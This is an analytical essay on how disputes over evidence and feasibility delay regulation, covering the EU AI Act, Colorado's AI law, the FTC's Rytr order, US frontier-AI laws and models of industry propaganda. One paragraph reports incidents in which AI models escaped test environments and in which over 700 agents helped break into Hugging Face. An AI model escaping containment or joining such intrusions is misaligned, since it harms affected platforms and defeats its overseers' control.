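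Missing criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals held up an EU law in much the same way, although in that case the Commission had missed its deadline. Here the legislature changed the date, which it is entitled to do. Because the dates are fixed, companies cannot use a further delay in the standards as a legal excuse. But the legislature could postpone the duties a second time, and nobody has to comply sooner if the standards arrive early.

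The deal permanently exempted AI in machinery from having to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules. AI Law Wiki attributes the exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The argument for avoiding duplicate rules is about cost, and it is reasonable if the machinery rules cover the same dangers.

Uuk (2026) reported in November that civil society organisations were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Critics of the delay can point out that people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan in 2027 will have less protection than the legislature promised in 2024. Nobody in the official debate seems to have justified the delay by claiming that such systems are harmless.

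### What the EU has enforced

National Law Review warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. The act's first bans had applied since February 2025, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that 2 August 2026 remained the application date for all provisions without a date of their own.

The rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots, also stayed on schedule. They had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

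The Commission's AI Office used these powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal questions to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office sent one set to developers of advanced models, asking about security, outside testing and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about it. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself.

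On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow.

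The companies hold most of the evidence about these incidents, but the Commission can now demand it and fine a company for a misleading answer.

The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The legislature was therefore willing to tighten the act where it considered the harm plain and the duty simple, since a developer does not need a technical standard to know that it may not sell an app for undressing people in photographs.

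### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act, signed on 17 May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Companies using such a system also had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and report any discrimination they found to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

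Governor Jared Polis had reservations about Colorado's AI Act when he signed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Companies objected at once, arguing that the requirements were unworkable, would discourage innovation and would weigh most heavily on smaller firms, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. After an attempt to amend the act failed in 2025, the legislature postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

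In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The act required companies to prevent even unintended differences in outcome between groups, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, the department reasoned that a company can prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race and sex into account, which it regards as discrimination in itself.

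That is a dispute about legal authority, but a defender of the law could contest its practical claim. A company can check whether its software rejects more women than men, and remove a misleading criterion, without considering anyone's sex in an individual decision.

On the day the Justice Department intervened in xAI's suit, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed with xAI to hold off on enforcing the state's AI law, and a federal judge approved the agreement within hours, according to Cole in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*. The agreement gave xAI much the same result as a stay, but no court decided who was right and xAI didn't have to show that it was likely to win.

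On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which followed the recommendations of a bipartisan committee. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says worries about overregulation led to the committee's creation, and lists the federal campaign against state AI laws and the EU's delay among the signs of those worries. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead" of his time. The stated reasons for the replacement were feasibility and cost, though the lawsuit probably made legislators more eager to act.

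The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programme, the annual assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) says a company must still tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. They can then ask it to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have the case reconsidered by a trained person who can overrule the software. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) says that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. It adds that small businesses are not exempt, although the burden on them was one of the main complaints about the old law.

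These rights help someone who suspects a particular decision was wrong, but they are much less useful for finding a pattern, because a rejected applicant sees only one case. The annual assessments would have made companies look for patterns, and some of what they found would have reached the attorney general. Colorado also gave up evidence about how common the problem is when it repealed them.

The new law applies from 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date, and companies again asked for more time. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the detailed rules should not apply until at least twelve months after their publication. Weiser's department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw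 replied that the promise does not bind the state and gives companies no basis for planning, and that the department had not estimated the cost of compliance. He was right that companies would have little time. The department adopted the final rules only in the second half of November, and they still needed a legal review and a 20-day wait after publication.

Enforcement could start even later. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the new law. Under the court's order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

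### The Rytr order

Rytr sells a writing assistant based on generative AI. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of helping people deceive shoppers through a tool that wrote customer reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* summarises the complaint, which said that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, and that its only use was probably to create fake ones. Rytr settled, and an order of 16 December 2024, which applied only to Rytr, banned it from offering any service for writing reviews.

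Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had dissented. Ferguson became chairman the next month, after Donald Trump returned to office. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on 22 December, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

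The Federal Trade Commission's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects both accusations in the complaint. The first was that Rytr had given others the means to deceive. The FTC now says that a supplier does this when it provides deceptive marketing material itself, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. Rytr had written no marketing material for its customers, its tool could produce an honest first draft, and the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any misuse or that anyone had published the reviews.

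The second accusation was unfairness. The law defines an unfair practice as one that "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury" that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC found that the complaint had not properly alleged an actual or likely injury. It also criticised the earlier commissioners for asserting, without evidence, that the tool had almost no legitimate use.

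Much of this is persuasive. Ferguson argued in his dissent that the same theory would also apply to makers of pencils, printers and anything else someone might use to write a false advertisement. The agency could have searched shopping sites for reviews written with Rytr, which would have been stronger evidence than the number of reviews its customers generated. Ferguson also took this position before the Action Plan existed, so there is no reason to think he invented it to satisfy the White House.

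The 2024 case still had some merit. Unlike a pencil, Rytr's tool could compose the false review itself, and it is hard to see how one customer could have tens of thousands of honest opinions to share. The statute requires only likely injury, so the agency did not have to wait for a shopper to lose money. Rytr settled before anyone tested the evidence, so the agency based the cancellation on what the complaint alleged, which does not establish that no shopper was misled. The agency also faulted the earlier commissioners for offering no evidence, but gave none itself that the ban held back innovation. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so neither party had any reason to defend the order.

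The FTC's official reason for vacating the order was legal, but it depended on a lack of evidence about harm, much as the benzene ruling did. In *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), Parker Poe expects the decision to rule out FTC cases that rely mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a product. Developers of tools that are open to misuse therefore face less risk of FTC action until someone can document what their customers did.

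### The state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that such laws share a core requirement that developers adopt, publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks.

California's AI law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026) lists its main duties: developers must publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents to the state and respect protections for employees who raise concerns. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* adds that members of the public can also report incidents. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

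New York's RAISE Act requires similar openness and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The technology site AlgeriaTech puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had originally approved fines ten times as high. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in March 2026. She argued that the result set a common standard with California. The act applies from 1 January 2027.

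Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which goes further by requiring developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says no other American jurisdiction requires this and describes the three laws as apparently coordinated.

These laws leave less room for doubt about the hazard than the benzene limit did. To penalise a developer for not publishing its safety plan, California only has to show that the plan is missing, not that the model is dangerous. This also limits what the laws can achieve, because a developer can publish a poor plan. An outside auditor in Illinois could at least find out whether the developer follows its plan.

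Opponents have focused on who should make the rules. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the national standard in practice, because so many AI companies are based there and its market is so large. That would be true of a good law or a bad one, so his point is about whether one state's voters should decide for everyone else.

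### The order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, gave the Commerce Department until 11 March 2026 to identify burdensome ones, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memorandum that created the task force on 9 January, quotes the order's argument that 50 different sets of rules make compliance "more challenging, particularly for start-ups".

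An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that Congress authorised earlier federal overrides of state rules, such as airline deregulation, whereas the task force has to win in court. Creating the task force did not in itself change any company's duties.

The Colorado intervention was the first lawsuit to follow, and it ended when the state replaced the law before the court had ruled on it. The threat to funding has had less visible effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an overview of the dispute published on 29 November, mentions the funding condition but no state that has lost money. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied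 that the agency has no power to override state law.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding the states' varying AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the association expects because companies would adopt AI faster. More than 90% of the estimated saving depends on a forecast of economic growth that rests on the association's own assumptions. Companies do face costs when states define the same product differently, but this estimate is little help in judging how large those costs are.

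Congress could override state AI laws, but so far it has declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill. A narrower proposal, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would stop states from adding requirements for frontier developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the proposal's three-year limit on the states, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

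Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that her Republican co-sponsor has not accepted the change. Under that version, Illinois could presumably keep its audits even if Congress required less.

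## Why a little doubt is enough: models and experiments

When governments have retreated from AI rules, they have mostly done so over feasibility, cost or legal authority, so we can learn little from those laws about how well doubt about a harm sways decision-makers. The effect of doubt is also hard to measure in the older disputes, because lawsuits, elections and costs were delaying the same rules at the same time. Philosophers have tried to isolate that effect with computer models, and psychologists with experiments.

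### A policymaker who also hears from a propagandist

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates a group of scientists comparing two options. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but they know only that it is either better than A or worse by the same amount. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while the others use A, which produces no new evidence about B. The scientists share their results with colleagues and revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A run ends when all the scientists are more than 99% sure that B is better, or when all have given up on it.

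Policymakers in the model start out sceptical of B. They listen to some of the scientists but run no experiments themselves. A propagandist, who can see every result and talk to every policymaker, wants them to prefer A. Nobody in the model fakes data or does bad research.

Suppose B succeeds 60% of the time, and everyone is trying to work out whether its success rate is 60% or 40%. Under Bayes' rule, the change in a person's odds then depends only on how many more successes than failures they have seen. Each extra success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each extra failure divides them by 1.5. A typical ten-trial study, with six successes and four failures, would raise a policymaker's confidence from 25%, the average starting point in the model, to 43%. A study with four successes and six failures would lower it from 25% to 13%.

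By chance alone, about 17% of ten-trial studies will show fewer than five successes. If 20 scientists each run one such study per round, three or four will get misleading results. The propagandist collects these studies and passes them on, a strategy that Weatherall and colleagues call selective sharing. On average, the misleading studies from one round contain about 9.4 more failures than successes. A policymaker who also listens to four of the scientists gets eight more successes than failures from them, which leaves a net 1.4 extra failures per round. After ten rounds, the policymaker's confidence in B would be about 0.1%, although every result was real and the full set of studies strongly favours B.

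Listening to a fifth scientist would add two more and narrowly tip the balance the right way. In the simulations, too, policymakers who consulted a larger share of the scientists tended to be harder to mislead.

Some of the propagandist's power comes from repetition, because a policymaker may hear of the same misleading study twice and count it twice. If the policymaker in the example could spot the duplicates, four scientists would be just enough. Weatherall and colleagues reran their simulations without double counting and found that the propagandist was weaker but the pattern was similar.

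For a law that already exists, it may matter more that a propagandist can cause a long delay without winning. Without the propagandist, the policymaker who listens to five scientists would on average be more than 50% sure of B after one round and 99% sure after two. With the propagandist, the balance improves by only 0.6 a round, so it takes about five rounds to pass 50% and 24 to reach 99%. The same misleading studies therefore cause a much longer delay when the decision requires near-certainty than when a harm need only be more likely than not, which is the standard the plurality set for OSHA in the benzene case.

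Earlier work with this kind of model found that scientists often do better when they take a long time to agree, because they are less likely to settle on a wrong answer after a run of unlucky results. But if the propagandist is winning, each extra round of debate brings more misleading studies, so policymakers are better off when scientists agree quickly.

### Why small studies help

The propagandist can also pay for research and publish only the results that favour A, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. Suppose there is money for 1,000 trials of B, which still succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows the average outcome when the propagandist divides these trials into studies of different sizes and publishes only those in which B succeeds less than half the time.

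| Trials per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study misleads | Studies to publish | Surplus of failures published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 17% | 17 | 47 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Ten-trial studies give the propagandist enough material to cancel about 24 typical studies of that size by honest scientists, while 100-trial studies usually give the propagandist nothing to publish. Nobody would take a one-trial study seriously, but the simulations suggest that the propagandist should run the smallest studies that people will accept.

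The size of honest studies matters for the same reason. When Weatherall and colleagues gave the scientists 100 trials a round to divide among themselves, policymakers ended up with more accurate beliefs if a few scientists ran large studies than if many ran small ones. Without a propagandist, the division made little difference. The researchers suggest that funding bodies pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing.

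This result has limits, some of which Weatherall and colleagues give in their appendix. If B is only very slightly better than A, larger studies can mislead more often. At a success rate of 50.1%, about 25% of two-trial studies have more failures than successes, compared with 37% of ten-trial studies and 45% of 100-trial studies. This happens because small studies often end in a tie, which supports neither option, and larger ones rarely do. A misleading result from a large study is also more convincing. For a very small risk, a somewhat larger study may therefore offer no protection, and only an enormous one would settle the question.

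In the model, studies also go wrong only by chance, but real studies can have flaws that adding participants cannot fix, as the reanalysis of the American Cancer Society's air pollution study showed.

Selective sharing is often the better of the two strategies for the propagandist. It costs little, it is hard to detect, and nobody can cite the studies' funding as a reason to dismiss them. It also gets easier as a field grows if each policymaker can follow only a few scientists, because a larger field mostly gives the propagandist more stray results to collect. By contrast, more honest scientists always help against biased production. The shared research can also be correct. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of the disease drew attention away from cigarettes.

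A reporter who tries to be fair can have a similar but milder effect. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one result for each side in every round. In the 60% example, the two results together favour B by about one success on average, while two randomly chosen studies would favour it by four. Policymakers in the simulations still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly. A hearing with one expert witness per side has a similar structure, unless someone also tells the judge how many experts support each side.

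Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot prove this happened with tobacco, so they rely on the historical record to show it. The policymakers in their model are also more trusting than most real officials, since they give the propagandist's studies the same weight as any others and never ask what is missing. An agency that reviews the whole literature is much harder to mislead this way. A mine operator could have sent MSHA only the few diesel studies that showed no link with lung cancer, but the agency would have known about the rest.

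### Funding researchers who already agree

Reviewing every study does not help if the literature has become one-sided. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that a literature can become one-sided without anyone changing a result or an opinion for money.

Their example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors hoped this would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who had proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that such drugs could make some patients worse, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Other researchers, notably Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks instead of years. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government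 panels, and their method became standard. When Winkle began to see signs of deadly side effects and test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

In 1989, a large trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had recommended the same method before the companies hired him, so he could honestly say that their money had not changed his views.

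In Holman and Bruner's similar model, twenty researchers test whether a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, is better than no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher uses a slightly different method, and some methods overstate the drug's success rate. A company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method overstates it by more than a set amount. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher, most likely one who runs many trials.

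Suppose each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials a round, and five of them use a method the company likes. Those five produce a quarter of the evidence. If the company pays for 100 more trials by each of the five, they produce 44%, and a newcomer has a 44% chance of learning their method. The next generation then starts with more researchers the company wants to fund. In the simulations, even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company could not favor one method over another.

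Public money made things worse if the funder rewarded the most productive researchers, since some of them were productive because of company funding. It helped when the funder ignored company-paid work in judging applicants, though that rule might be hard to defend to a researcher whose company-funded trials were excellent.

The journalists who found that 17 of 18 toxicology editors had industry ties could not show that money had shaped the editors' views on hormone-disrupting chemicals. On Holman and Bruner's account, money need not have changed those views, because companies could have chosen the editors for views they already held. The effect on the field might be much the same. The heart drugs also show how a field can recover. Many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger, and the trial succeeded because it measured deaths.

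### What a hint of disagreement does to the public

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how far scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Saying that 80% of scientists agreed, instead of 98%, was enough to make people doubt the problem and to reduce support for acting on it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about a scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume scientists agree unless told otherwise, so a campaign only has to make a few dissenters visible.

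That inference may not hold where a campaign has run for decades. In a 27-country experiment on climate change, 72% of participants already underestimated the share of climate scientists who agree that people are causing it. Their average guess was 12 percentage points below the true figure of at least 97%.

Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two American experiments to measure the effect of one piece of misinformation, a petition whose organisers claimed that 31,487 American scientists rejected man-made climate change. That figure sounds large partly because it leaves out how many scientists did not sign. In the larger experiment, with 755 people, those who saw the petition estimated on average that 63% of climate scientists agreed that climate change is man-made, compared with 72% among those who did not see it. Their support for action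 was also lower, at 5.24 against 5.44. After adjusting for people's earlier answers, the petition accounted for about 6% of the remaining variation in the estimates but only 2% of the variation in support.

In the other experiment, 207 people first read that 97% of climate scientists agree. Half of them saw the petition a week later, and their average estimate of that agreement was 83%, compared with 90% for the rest. The difference in support for action was small enough to be due to chance.

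Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, tested whether a warning in advance would help. They used the same petition, but first explained to some participants how tobacco advertisements had used fake experts to suggest a scientific debate. Without the warning, the petition made strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept that people are changing the climate, but it had little effect on participants who had been warned. The warning did not mention the petition's own claims, so a health ministry could in principle use the same text against many campaigns, as long as it reached people before the campaigns did.

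Telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change raises their estimates of that consensus but has little effect on their own beliefs or worry. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compared people who read the 97% figure with people who read an unrelated message. The sample of 10,527 included a third group, who also read that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis. Effects are reported as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. For estimates of the consensus, d was 0.47, which puts the average reader of the 97% message above about 68% of the comparison group. For the belief that people cause climate change it was 0.10, and for worry 0.05.

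The effect on support for public action was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.08. The average reader was therefore more supportive than about 51% of the comparison group, barely above the 50% expected if the message had no effect. Adding the word "crisis" did not help. The volunteers were not representative of their countries, since 68% had a university degree, and they read the message only once. But Većkalov and colleagues note that earlier reviews also found little effect on policy preferences.

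Some psychologists still think that changing people's view of the scientific consensus gradually changes their beliefs, then their worry, and finally their support for policy. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a critical reanalysis of an influential 2015 experiment, objects that the links after the first were only correlations. The experiment randomly assigned the message, so it could show that the message changed people's estimates of the consensus. People who think scientists agree also tend to want action, but that doesn't mean one causes the other. The same objection applies to Logemann and colleagues' evidence for a similar chain, but not to their direct comparison of people who did and did not see the petition.

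### The evidence officials receive

All these experiments tested members of the public, who can pressure a legislature, as they did over saccharin. After a law passes, however, agencies and courts make most decisions about enforcing it, and nobody in these experiments had to read a full scientific record, give written reasons or face an opposing lawyer. A judge usually gets something like Cook's warning, because the other side will explain what is wrong with a study. A little doubt was enough in the benzene case, mainly because OSHA had the burden of proof, but it was not enough to overturn the EPA's 2009 climate finding in court.

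Researchers have come closer to the real decisions by examining what companies send to regulators. Hemmerich and colleagues studied comments on tobacco rules proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration. As Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they found that opponents relied more than supporters on sources that had not been peer-reviewed or that had conflicts of interest. (Tran and colleagues' own study of comments on US AI policy found that businesses offered less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length.)

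*‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* examined the 74 pieces of evidence that the big tobacco companies cited when Britain consulted on plain cigarette packaging. Of these, 35 had financial connections to the industry and only two had been peer-reviewed. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations in the consultation* compared 21 industry submissions on e-cigarette rules in New Zealand with 36 from health organisations. Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of the industry's sources and 64% of the health organisations'. About 15% of the industry's sources had links to tobacco companies, compared with 4% of the health organisations'.

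A source without peer review can still be right. The evidence that tobacco companies cited in Britain included 24 items from government or parliament, and a company arguing about smuggling or cost may find little relevant research in journals. Peer review does not guarantee independence either, since 11 of the 18 tobacco-linked sources in the New Zealand industry submissions had passed it. An official could reasonably use a lack of peer review or a link to the tobacco industry to decide which sources to check first, but not which are wrong.

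None of these comparisons measures whether the weaker evidence worked. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which suggests that doubt asserted without evidence would have little influence on them. Tran and colleagues also describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a public comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often discussed comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, apparently to protect the rule in court. An objection can take up staff time before an agency can issue a rule, even if it doesn't change the rule.

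## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares eleven laws, rules and orders. One row covers hexavalent chromium, a metal compound used in chrome plating, alloys and pigments. Because it causes lung cancer, OSHA promised in the 1990s to limit it more strictly. Each delay runs from the date a duty or decision was due to the date it arrived or is now due, or to mid-November 2026 if there is no such date.

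| Law or rule | Expert agreement on the harm | What opponents or officials asked for | Where enforcement stopped | Delay in years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene limit, US, 1978 | Strong on leukaemia, weak on the risk at 10 ppm | Proof of a significant risk | Courts | Almost 10 | New rule with a risk estimate, 1987 |
| Fine-particle limit, US, 1997 | Fairly strong, with doubts about the cause | Raw health data | It did not stop | None traceable to the demand | Reanalysis in 2000, court ruling in 2002 |
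| Diesel limit in mines, US, 2001 | Fairly strong | An unfinished study, then more time | Agency reopened the rule | 2.3 for the final limit | Phased-in limit, 2008 |
| Hormone-disruptor criteria, EU, due 2013 | Strong on the definition, divided on safe doses | A study of costs, proof about safe doses | Commission adopted no criteria | 3.7 | Court ruling in 2015, criteria in 2017 |
| Chromium limit, US, proposal due 1995 | Strong | A better study | Agency proposed no rule | 9.6 for the proposal | Court-ordered deadline |
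| Silica limit in mines, US, 2024 | Very strong | Proof that mines can comply | Court stay, then reopening | 1.6 for coal, 0.6 for other mines | Nothing yet |
| Greenhouse gas finding, US, 2009 | Very strong | A new look at the science, then clearer legal authority | Agency repealed the finding and vehicle limits | 0.6 since the repeal took effect | Nothing yet |
| Saccharin ban, US, proposed 1977 | Strong for rats, not for people | Better evidence about people | Congress suspended the ban | The ban never began | FDA withdrew the proposal, 1991 |
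| AI Act high-risk duties, EU, 2024 | Not the issue | Time to finish technical standards | Legislature moved the dates | 1.3, or 1 for AI in products | New dates in 2027 and 2028 |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Not the issue | Lighter duties, a later start | Legislature, and an agreement in court | 0.9 | Narrower law from 2027 |
| Rytr order, US, 2024 | Untested | Evidence of injury | Agency cancelled its order | Permanent | Nothing |

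Disputes attract attention when enforcement stops, so the table probably makes demands for proof look more successful than they usually are. The delays also began at different stages. OSHA had issued a final limit for benzene but had not yet proposed a new one for chromium.

### Who is able to wait

In many of the delays, an official had to reach a conclusion before the law could bind anyone, so a company that wanted delay only had to keep the official from reaching one. OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could lower the benzene limit, and the Commission had to define hormone disruptors before it could refuse to approve them.

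Legislators can delay a law even when it leaves officials little discretion. The Delaney clause left the FDA almost nothing to decide once rats fed saccharin had developed cancer, but Congress suspended the ban before it took effect. The EU's legislature also moved the AI Act's dates without anyone making a finding about harm. Removing officials' discretion does make delay harder, since opponents must win over a majority of legislators instead of one agency head.

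The 1997 particle limit is a different kind of exception, because the EPA had to make a finding but did not wait for the reanalysis.

### How the argument changes

As experts come to agree, opponents tend to argue less about the hazard and more about feasibility and legal authority. Industry groups disputed the danger of silica when they fought OSHA's limit, but those who challenged the same limit for mines argued mainly about feasibility and authority. The EPA dropped its scientific case against the greenhouse gas finding within seven months and kept its legal case.

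In the chromium case, however, delay increased as the evidence improved. OSHA had said it was waiting for a Johns Hopkins University study, which appeared in August 2000 and confirmed the cancer risk. In December 2001, OSHA reclassified the rule from a high priority to a "long-term action". In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002), appeals judge Becker called it "exceptionally rare" for an agency to demote a rule just after getting more convincing evidence. The EPA likewise reopened the climate science in 2025, although scientists agreed more strongly than in 2009. Both decisions followed a change of president, which may explain them better than the research does.

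Companies argued from early on that the European and Colorado AI laws were unworkable, so an argument about feasibility does not mean that anyone has conceded the hazard.

### Stays and emergency rules

A scientific dispute can take years to delay a rule, while a court can suspend one in days, as happened with the silica limit for mines. But the government did not oppose that stay. It did oppose a request by young people to suspend the repeal of the climate finding, and a court took about five months to deny that request.

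Doubt about the harm can also lead a court to block a rule quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983. Such standards take effect at once, and OSHA must replace them with permanent ones within six months. Courts stayed or struck down at least part of five of the nine.

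OSHA issued an emergency standard for asbestos, which was already known to be dangerous. It estimated that six months under a lower exposure limit would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The court found this estimate too uncertain to prove a grave danger over so short a period, and noted that OSHA could achieve much of the benefit by enforcing the existing limit. By 2012 OSHA had not issued another emergency standard.

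### Losing slowly

Opponents of a rule can gain from delaying it even if they fail to weaken it. The oil industry ended up with the same benzene limit it had fought, but almost ten years later. If complying with a rule would cost a company $10 million a year, a ten-year delay saves it $100 million.

The demand for the Six Cities data is the clearest case in which opponents lost without gaining time. In the chromium case, the industry lost the dispute over timing but got a weaker limit than OSHA had proposed. The opponents of the saccharin ban won, and later evidence supported them.

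### What procedure does on its own

Regulators can take many years even when nobody disputes the science. GAO found that the 58 significant safety and health standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took an average of 93 months from the first public notice to the final rule, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. The average counts only finished standards, so it leaves out the slowest work, such as the silica standard, which OSHA had been working on since 1997 and had not finished when GAO reported.

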